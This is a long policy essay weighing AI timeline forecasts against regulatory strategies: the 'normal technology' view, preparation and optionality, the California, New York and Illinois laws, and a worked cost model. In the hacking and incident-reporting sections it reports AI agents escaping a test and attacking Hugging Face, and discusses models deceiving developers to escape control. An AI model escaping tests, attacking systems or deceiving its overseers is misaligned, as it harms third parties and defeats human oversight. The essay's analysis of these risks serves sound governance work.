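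This position is consistent, but it means that model releases and benchmark scores can provide hardly any evidence against their thesis. They concede that many readers find it "almost tautological". Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would be real evidence against it, and they recommend watching the adoption rate.

In a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan presented new evidence from his team's tests of models that three frontier companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70 percent accurate might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on any task, which would make it almost useless for automation. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished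 between these two cases.

He also argued that writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and being accountable for it. AI has made coding much faster without reducing the other work.

It is harder to say what happens if AI starts to build better versions of itself, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Many in the field assume this would lead almost automatically to AGI and then superintelligence, but Narayanan thinks they are treating separate kinds of progress as one. AI is much better at tasks whose results a computer can check, so self-improvement might make models faster and more efficient without making them more creative. Some obstacles are also outside the laboratory. Clinical trials of a new treatment, for example, often take 10 to 15 years, however clever its inventor.

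Tests of research agents give him some support. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay on two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In the underlying study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on questions from unpublished papers. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, however, and METR's later study of Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up research considerably while people still direct it.

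Narayanan has become slightly more cautious. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would apply even if AI improved itself. In July 2026 he said it was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurred, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but the qualification makes his position depend partly on a forecast of whether such a discontinuity will occur.

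### Resilience and regulation by sector

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the approach of multiplying the harm of an AI catastrophe by its probability and choosing the policy with the best expected result. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

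Their main recommendation is resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They want governments to:

- fund research on AI risks and hire more technical experts
- require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems
- collect reports of AI failures and build early warning systems
- protect whistleblowers and independent researchers
- help defenders, such as software companies facing cyberattacks, to adopt AI.

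Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies because they would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. Several resemble the duties in Anthropic's framework. Narayanan and Kapoor more cautiously favour competition between developers, open models that anyone can download, and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

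Each industry's regulators would write the rules for particular uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo and lost its licence, which was a large part of why it fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out worse. Its harms are hard to trace to any one algorithm, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others social media, so they want governments to collect evidence early.

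Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, has a smaller role. Supporters of regulating AI as an ordinary technology think liability suits AI better than rules that depend on predicting harms before a product is in use. But victims may struggle to prove what caused their injury, and the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

Sector regulation also leaves a gap that matters for AGI. An agent that escapes during a developer's internal test isn't yet a medical device, a car or a financial product, so it isn't clear which regulator would be responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor's transparency rules might reveal the problem, but somebody would still need the power to act.

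### Why they oppose limits on who may build AI

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, bans on open models and export controls on chips. These limits would make sense if the main danger were a superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits would be hard to enforce and would leave society more fragile.

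The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training is getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce the limits. Many products would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers would have the access they need to find problems. Defenders could lose AI tools that determined attackers would build for themselves.

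They also doubt that developers can make a model impossible to misuse. A criminal might ask it to write a persuasive email and use other software to choose the victim and steal the password. The model cannot distinguish this request from ordinary marketing. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

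In May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* defended this part of the case separately. It was a reply to Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which had discussed the view of AI as a general-purpose technology like the car. According to the reply, Thompson accepted the argument about jobs but thought that AI's unpredictable new abilities justified restrictions on what companies could release.

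Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that attackers don't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well governments prepare, rather than on slow diffusion. They pointed out that automated tools had been "superhuman" at finding software vulnerabilities for years, and that defenders had turned these tools to their own advantage. The transition was still disruptive, and in the internet's early years teenagers could bring down major websites.

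They estimated that restrictions on frontier models could gain a few months at most, because open models were only months behind. Nuclear controls had worked better because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They did not oppose every restriction. They considered chip export controls modest, and thought that well-run government testing before release could help defenders prepare. A testing law like Amodei's is thus closer to their position than a permanent licensing scheme.

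Blocking a model for a few months can be valuable if hospitals and power companies use the time to repair their systems. *AI as Normal Technology* gives a discouraging account of whether American government could help them do this. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the paper says the federal government isn't known for being good at this. The paper's argument shows that resilience would be better than nonproliferation if governments did both competently. It is less clear what a government should do when it can block a model next week but can't secure its hospitals for years.

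Some opponents of the "normal" label accept much of the policy that comes with it. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects don't show AI to be continuous with past technologies. But it supports a similar conclusion, that Western countries should not slow the development of their defences, on the grounds that AI is so unusual.

The AI Futures Project's deeper objection is about catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions on a huge scale. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative" because further research might show that it is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The comparison supports their call for research, but astronomers could measure the asteroid's path years in advance, and nobody has a comparable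 way to find out whether a future AI will be safe.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, also opposes early restrictions, but his argument doesn't depend on a forecast. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that the technology would cause serious harm. He thinks courts and existing agencies can deal with most problems later. He credits this approach for much of the commercial internet's success in the United States, and he doubts, based on regulators' past record, that they can foresee what a new technology will do.

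Thierer's argument could therefore still hold if AGI arrived in 2028, while Narayanan and Kapoor's would be hard to defend if AGI then spread through the economy in two years. Thierer's argument is more vulnerable to irreversible harm, because it relies on fixing problems later.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, because regulation can help an industry grow. For example, a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce grow, and clear federal rules in 2016 helped the drone industry.

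### Whose interests do AGI forecasts serve?

Other critics focus on who benefits from talk about AGI more than on how fast AI will spread. Belsunces Gonçalves connects AGI forecasts to venture capital, which makes money by backing companies long before they are profitable. An investor who claims to be protecting humanity's distant future can present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. On this account, the forecasts also make private companies look like the rightful managers of a technology that voters should control.

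If AI is a normal technology, legislators who organise policy around AGI may neglect people whom AI is already harming. Narayanan and Kapoor share this concern. They think the most important dangers would then include discrimination, mass surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press. A review of their essay in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, stresses that their argument against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

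Watters (2026) rejected the name "normal technology" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would ideally have called their essay "AI as Technology", but they feared that this would not convey their disagreement with people who think AI is exceptional.

The complaint about motives is useful for deciding whose forecasts to check most carefully. But attention to catastrophe doesn't necessarily take attention away from present harms, since a duty to report incidents could help with both.

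### The evidence on adoption, jobs and hacking

The best evidence for the slow view comes from adoption data. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census data showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, it would take about another thirteen years to reach every firm. But new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, and the share of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much they use it.

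The evidence on jobs is more mixed. Narayanan points out that employment has grown among radiologists, despite a famous prediction ten years ago that their job would nearly disappear within five years, and has stayed roughly stable among translators. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

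The absence of widespread displacement supports the prediction of gradual change. The gap among young workers weakens the more comforting suggestion that AI will mainly help people do their jobs, though the gap alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. A profession can keep its total employment steady for years while hiring fewer beginners, so Narayanan's examples don't rule out a decline in entry-level hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor did warn of large job losses in particular occupations, so the gap weakens their optimism about work more than their timetable.

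Hacking is much harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. *Path to Astra* reports that the company had rated another model "Critical" by September. These are OpenAI's own ratings, but its agents did attack Hugging Face in July. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Both claims now look too strong, because the attack began in a test and the agents escaped. The attack does support the pair's demand for better cyber defences, since Hugging Face needed protection whatever the agents intended.

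Narayanan was still comparing AI to past technological revolutions in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*. People with short timelines can accept much of this comparison and still disagree with him about safety, because AI could transform a laboratory well before it transforms the economy. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the help AI already gives developers in filtering data and writing code from its wider effects, which depend on adoption and other bottlenecks that better models may not remove.

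One company could be using an automated AI researcher while most firms still used AI mainly to draft emails, and national employment figures would not show this. Slow adoption is therefore a poor reason to delay inspecting AI laboratories.

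## The case for preparing now and regulating on evidence

A government can find out what happens inside AI laboratories before it decides what they may build. Supporters of the third position want governments to work in that order. The legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make this case most fully. By optionality they mean keeping as many responses as possible available to democratic governments. They start from four assumptions:

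1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology this powerful that has military as well as civilian uses.
4. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so governments can't wait until it exists.

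Winter and Bullock don't defend the first assumption, but it requires much less than a forecast of AGI in 2027. Someone whose best guess is 2045 could still see a real chance of AGI by 2036. The fourth assumption matters most, because an agency that could hire experts and learn to test frontier models in a few weeks could safely wait for the danger to appear.

### Why they reject both laissez-faire and strict precaution

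Winter and Bullock share much of Adam Thierer's distrust of regulators. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power probably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as militarily important as nuclear fission, governments will eventually step in, and an unprepared government is likely to do it badly. Winter and Bullock suspect that people who would leave AI to the market tacitly assume it won't become that powerful.

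Even the compelling case that Thierer demands before any restriction requires information, and at present most of it belongs to the developers.

The strictest form of the precautionary principle forbids any risky activity until whoever proposes it proves it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject this because it would stop transformative AI for the foreseeable future and ignores the harm regulation can do. They take more seriously the argument that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. They reply that authoritarian states would probably continue AI research if democracies restricted it. AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes could be infinite on both sides.

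The point about authoritarian states doesn't rebut the case for an international halt. The point about infinite stakes shows that the extinction argument can't settle the matter alone, but it doesn't show that AI is as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. Winter and Bullock rely on what they admit is a rough heuristic, that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. That heuristic comes from technologies whose mistakes people survived and corrected, so it is least reliable for the irreversible harms that worry supporters of binding rules.

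They are also sceptical of detailed rules that try to anticipate a technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Such rules are hard to remove once agencies and companies have organised around them.

Finally, Winter and Bullock address people who want a treaty or a moratorium. They argue that neither has a realistic chance of becoming law soon, so these people should back preparation while they keep campaigning.

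### Spending almost without limit

The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should devote an almost unlimited amount of money, effort and political capital to preparation. Their measures cost companies very little, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Any realistic sum is small compared with a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, they write, the other 5 percent would justify the cost a thousand times over.

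This calculation is too simple, because the value of a 5 percent chance of success depends on how much success would achieve. A slightly better testing office might barely change how the transition goes. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use the risk of catastrophe to defend almost any level of precautionary spending. Political capital is also scarcer than money, because a senator who uses it on one bill has less for the next.

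But most of the measures are cheap enough to justify without this argument. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little.

### What each measure keeps open

Requiring AI developers to report to the government lets officials write a precise rule later. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Regular reports would also have given an agency practice in handling companies' secrets before an emergency. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

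Public transparency is a safeguard in case the agency misses something. Researchers and journalists can read what companies publish, and voters can demand action when officials don't take it. But publication can expose trade secrets, so Winter and Bullock want the most sensitive details to go only to the government.

Audits help a government decide whether it can keep relying on companies' own safety plans. An auditor can check whether a plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Without audits, legislators worried about a company's promises would have to either trust the company or replace its promises with detailed rules. Audits burden companies somewhat more than reports do, but some leading developers have asked to be audited.

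Whistleblower protection gives officials a chance to act on dangers that a company would rather hide. The danger need not involve a crime. Winter and Bullock write that Anthropic probably wouldn't have broken any law if it had released Claude Mythos Preview to everyone without warning. They support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would protect employees who tell an agency about a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law.

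Information sharing makes a joint response possible. Winter and Bullock want antitrust guidance that lets companies exchange safety findings. They also want secure channels between government agencies and more exchanges like those between the British institute and CAISI. Agencies with different expertise can't set up such channels in the middle of an emergency.

A government with its own testing staff can check a developer's claims. Without that staff, it might have to choose between believing the developer and blocking the model. Companies can pay several times what agencies can, so Winter and Bullock suggest higher salaries, faster hiring and a reserve corps of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

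They also want better protection for model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. A government that finds a dangerous ability can ask the developer to delay the release, but a delay achieves little if a foreign intelligence service has already copied the weights.

Governments can also lose options by passing a law. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium that, in its original form, would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so if the moratorium had passed, Congress probably wouldn't have soon reversed it or replaced the state laws with federal ones. Winter and Bullock think Congress should override state laws only after it has decided how to handle the same subject itself.

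### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have tried parts of this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

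AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

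Each large developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. An engineer who discovered a danger while working on something else might not be protected.

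SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and doesn't specify how safe models must be. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own plan, but that is a small sum for a company of this size, and a company that fears fines could write a vaguer plan. The law also gives the state no power to block a dangerous model. It gives legislators better information for a later decision but does little to control the danger in the meantime.

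New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The New York law also requires companies to publish safety frameworks that cover the models they use internally. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that only Illinois requires independent audits.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it happened. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the auditor's report, with some redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

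These auditors check whether the company obeys the law and has good internal controls, but the law doesn't require them to judge whether the company's safety plan is good enough. A company could pass by following a weak plan. Illinois has therefore adopted only half of the auditing that Winter and Bullock want.

All three laws have a more serious gap. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), that neither the California nor the New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack in July. Illinois uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, which counts loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, as does the definition in Anthropic's framework. A model that deceives its developer to escape its controls counts only if this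 happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A government that plans to regulate on evidence needs to hear about near misses, because the worst accidents may be irreversible. Several bills in Congress would help. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require developers to report critical incidents to the federal government within 72 hours and state whether each incident involved a model in internal use.

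The federal government may also be better equipped to receive the confidential reports. Winter and Bullock think states generally lack the capacity to handle detailed secret information securely. California and Illinois have made it easier to move reporting to the federal government later, because they let companies satisfy state incident rules by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved.

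### Which policies depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues offer a way to decide which measures a government should adopt before it knows when AGI will arrive. Some measures make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or in 2050, such as hiring technical experts, testing models, tracking trends in AI abilities and setting up international forums. They would also remain useful if AGI came from a completely different technology, because skilled testers can learn to test new systems.

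Other measures depend on a timeline. Officials who impose aggressive safety requirements in the near term assume that AGI is close, while those who take a wait-and-see approach to workers assume that it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly and reconsider their policies as evidence accumulates. By this distinction, Amodei's waiting period for new models makes sense only if AGI is close, while a duty to report incidents is reasonable on any timeline.

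The division is less clear when officials set a budget. A testing office is useful on any timeline, but a minister who expects AGI in 2028 has more reason to hire a hundred people this year.

The three stages that Sarma and colleagues distinguish also indicate what evidence to wait for. Security policy follows demonstrated abilities, help for workers follows observed effects, and support for innovation continues throughout. A laboratory demonstration may not be enough to justify a new security rule, though, so officials should also ask whether the ability gives attackers an advantage over defenders in practice.

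Governments using this framework still need some forecasts. For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing laboratory too early does far less harm than meeting a dangerous AI ability unprepared. For workers, they assume change will be slow enough to observe. They want support programmes ready beforehand partly because voters may stop supporting AI development if the government neglects people who lose their jobs.

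### Five tests for a low-regret policy

A low-regret measure wastes little, or is still useful, if AGI comes late or never. IFP published 23 recommendations of this kind on 6 August 2026, in response to the AI employees' letter about pacing. It suggests that if automated AI research became too dangerous, companies should move computing power and staff from the riskiest work to safety research and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The recommendations are meant to make this shift possible, but IFP doesn't recommend making it yet, and Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its drawbacks. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) says the recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options.

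IFP thinks any measure adopted now should meet five tests:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little or brings clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
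- It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

One recommendation is for Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for about 184 staff under IFP's earlier plan. This does well on most of the tests. Better testing of AI models wouldn't itself stop anyone from using existing AI, and the staff could study hacking and biological risks even if AI research never became fully automated. Careful companies would have little to fear from a competent tester. If AGI were still decades away, the government would have spent a modest sum on testing expertise it needed anyway.

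Misuse is harder to rule out. IFP wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies, report directly to a senior White House or cabinet official, and help shape export controls. An office with staff inside every lab could help the government use powers such as June's export controls on Fable 5 more sensibly, or help it pressure a company that had displeased the president. Congress could reduce the danger by separating CAISI's testers from the officials who enforce the rules.

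Another recommendation is for CAISI and the industry to form a consortium to develop verification technology, which would let rivals check that they are all keeping an agreement. Devices in a data centre could measure power use to infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the computations, or use a trusted AI system that reported only whether a company had broken the agreement and then wiped its memory. These methods are immature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them.

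Verification is particularly fair to cautious companies, which could slow down without simply trusting their rivals to do the same. It could also allow an agreement to restrict only the most dangerous research. It is less useful if that research never becomes dangerous, because an agreement may then be unnecessary. IFP points to other uses, such as proving that companies don't train models on dangerous virology data. The benefits of verification are less certain than those of a testing office, but the early costs are also small. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. Governments could misuse verification devices to watch lawful computing, so the devices' privacy protections matter as much as their measurements.

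The five tests don't cover whether a measure would bring dangerous AI closer, which matters to people with short timelines. IFP's list includes more electricity and easier data centre construction, which it wants to preserve America's lead. Neither would slow the spread of existing AI, and both would be useful if AGI came late. But they could also speed up the automated research that the rest of the list prepares for.

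### Could preparation become a reason never to act?

Winter and Bullock would regulate when it becomes clear that regulation is necessary, but they don't say what evidence would make it clear. Well-informed people drew opposite conclusions from METR's study of Anthropic, and they could do the same with the next study. A company that disliked regulation could always support another year of reporting instead. Amodei, who had favoured starting with transparency, decided in June 2026 that it was no longer enough, but a legislator could look at the same incidents and ask for more evidence.

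Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough. They write that if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing, substantive regulation could be both necessary and politically inevitable. Experience in the states gives them some support. About nine months after Newsom signed California's transparency law, Illinois copied most of it and added audits, so the first law didn't satisfy everyone who wanted regulation. But adding audits is a much smaller step than giving an agency the power to block a model.

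IFP's more practical answer is for CAISI to work with companies and outside experts on guidelines that set out in advance which risks from automated research would be unacceptable and how to respond to them. Officials would then have a plan when they needed one. But IFP does not ask the government or the companies to commit to the plan, so they could still ignore it.

This objection is serious because a government that keeps all its options open can still choose to do nothing. It could prevent this by writing triggers into law, but it would lose some of the flexibility that Winter and Bullock value. It would also have to choose the triggers well, and Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed several remarkable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy.

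### If AGI arrives before the preparations are ready

Lead times are a problem for this position. If governments need years to build capacity, as its supporters argue, and AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, much of that capacity won't exist yet. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, while the AI Futures Project thinks an automated AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they propose may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and do the quickest ones first.

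A government could start collecting reports fairly soon, but hiring a large testing staff would take longer, and developing verification technology would probably take longer still. If countries needed an agreement before that technology was ready, IFP expects they would have to rely on intelligence agencies and intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. Cyber defence is already urgent. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, leaving the United States about four months to prepare.

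Winter and Bullock reply that partial preparation would still help. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, has forecast that the US government will take over the development of transformative AI, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Winter and Bullock argue that even if he is right, a hurried government project would go better with good information and qualified staff.

That is a good reason to start preparing, whatever the timeline, but a much weaker reason to delay binding rules, because AGI might arrive before a government's experts are ready. People who expect AGI very soon can therefore accept nearly all of Winter and Bullock's measures while rejecting their advice to hold back on stricter regulation.

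### Misuse of the new powers

A stronger regulator may be tempted to regulate too much. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this danger but say that most of their measures give the government information rather than power over companies. Agencies do become more powerful when legislators let them write and update the rules, and flexible procedures can leave the public with less say. Winter and Bullock would therefore limit what legislators delegate and have elected politicians supervise the agencies.

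In the United States, they want both Congress and the White House to do this. But their own example of abuse is the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. White House supervision offers little protection against abuse by the executive branch, so Congress and the courts would have to provide most of it.

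Partly for this reason, Winter and Bullock don't recommend expanding emergency powers, although the government might need to act very quickly if an AI system escaped human control. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Officials would first need reliable ways to test whether a system would refuse.

Refusing to build new capacity wouldn't prevent abuse either. The government didn't need a new AI regulator to act against Anthropic, and an administration without powers designed for AI may use older ones instead. Still, giving officials information is less dangerous than letting them shut down a company, which is a good reason to hire the testing staff first.

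Some people would limit the government's role by letting private bodies regulate AI companies. Dean Ball has proposed one such system, and Gillian Hadfield and Clark have proposed another. In both, a government office decides which private regulators are competent and can remove those that aren't. That office would need many of the same experts.

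## Which mistake costs more, regulating too early or too late

Nobody can be sure of regulating AI at the right moment, so some people argue that governments should at least choose the less harmful mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe the usual version of this argument, in which preparing too late looks much worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards, and countries with a more coherent strategy could take the lead. If governments prepared in the 2020s and transformative AI didn't arrive until 2050, they would have paid early for experts, testing facilities and monitoring, all of which they could use in the meantime.

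Sarma and colleagues also give the case against regulating early. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Rules that come too soon can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open models and keep defenders from using existing AI tools. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. These harms are spread across many people and many years, so officials easily underrate them compared with a vivid catastrophe.

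The two arguments are mostly about different policies. The first compares a disaster with the price of some laboratories and salaries, which makes a good case for preparing. The second is mainly about restrictions. A government could accept both and still not know whether to restrict developers now. Favoring measures that make sense on any timeline doesn't settle the question either, because a strict rule may work very well in one future and badly in another.

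### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the choice clearer. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives within a given period, such as the next five years, and suppose that:

- AGI without any rules would cost society 100.
- Binding rules would avert 40 of that loss.
- The rules themselves would cost 5 if AGI came, and 10 if it didn't, because companies would then bear the burden for the whole period.
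- Preparing would cost 1 and let the government impose the same rules later, but only if a warning came in time. The chance of such a warning is q.

Compared with doing nothing, binding now gains 35 (40 minus 5) if AGI comes and loses 10 if it doesn't:

value of binding now = 35p − 10(1 − p) = 45p − 10

Preparing gains the same 35, but only if AGI comes and the warning comes in time:

value of preparing = 35pq − 1

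If q is 0.6, preparing is worth 21p − 1, and the two policies are equally good when p is 0.375. At a 20 percent chance of AGI, preparing is worth 3.2 and binding now is worth −1. At a 50 percent chance, preparing is worth 9.5 and binding now is worth 12.5.

The answer changes a great deal with q:

| Chance of a warning in time (q) | Preparing beats doing nothing if p is above | Binding now beats preparing if p is above |
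|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

Two ministers who agree about when AGI will arrive can therefore disagree about policy if only one of them trusts the government to react in time. If q, the chance that the government reacts in time, is below about 0.13, preparing is never the best choice, and the government should either impose binding rules on developers now or spend nothing on preparation.

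Forecasts still matter, because two sensible people can use the same reasoning with different forecasts and reach opposite conclusions. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, and at that value of p, preparing beats binding in every row of the table. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, a range that includes the dividing line between the two policies for q = 0.6. The two forecasts concern different kinds of AI, and the costs are made up, so the comparison doesn't show which policy is right.

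The threshold also depends on the other numbers. With q at 0.6, if the harm from premature rules were 5 instead of 10, binding now would be better above a 21 percent chance of AGI. If the harm were 20, it would be better only above 56 percent. Early rules might also be less effective. If legislators who acted now aimed at the wrong danger and averted only 30 of the loss, while better-informed legislators could still avert 40 later, the threshold would rise from 37.5 to 64 percent.

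People who fear extinction would object that a loss of 100 is far too small. If the loss were 1,000 and rules averted 400 of it, binding now would be the better choice above a chance of about 5 percent. The asymmetry argument is strongest in this case but also least reliable, because the result depends almost entirely on a guess about how much the rules would help.

The example leaves out false alarms, in which a prepared government might impose rules when no AGI was coming. Including them would make preparing less attractive. The example also assumes that a government would adopt all binding rules at once, although it could start with the least burdensome.

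### The value of waiting for information

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it can be better to wait before making an irreversible choice, such as whether to develop a natural area. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dam worth 20 would flood a valley that is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing, and a survey next year will show which. Building now has an expected value of 5, the dam's 20 minus the valley's average value of 15. Waiting a year costs 2 in lost electricity, but the government then builds only if the valley is worthless. It has an even chance of gaining 18, so waiting has an expected value of 9.

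Waiting is better because the government can still act on the survey. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open option value. It exists even if the government has no special dislike of risk, but only when useful information will arrive and one of the choices is hard to undo. If the government could drain the valley and restore it for free, it might as well build at once.

People usually apply this argument to AI itself. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. Nuclear weapons, for example, permanently altered how great powers think about war, and other technologies become so embedded in society that people's lives depend on them. A company can't recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights, and people won't forget how to build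 one. On this reasoning, developers should go slowly while researchers find out how dangerous the technology is.

But a law can also be hard to undo. *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI*, a commentator's newsletter, cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which has required environmental reviews of US federal projects since 1970. It claims that little changed for decades even though the law's drawbacks were obvious almost from the beginning. Environmental groups would dispute this. Still, people who have organised their work around a law usually want to keep it. Repeal also doesn't make up for the companies that people would have founded without the law. On this reasoning, legislators should go slowly while they find out which rules work.

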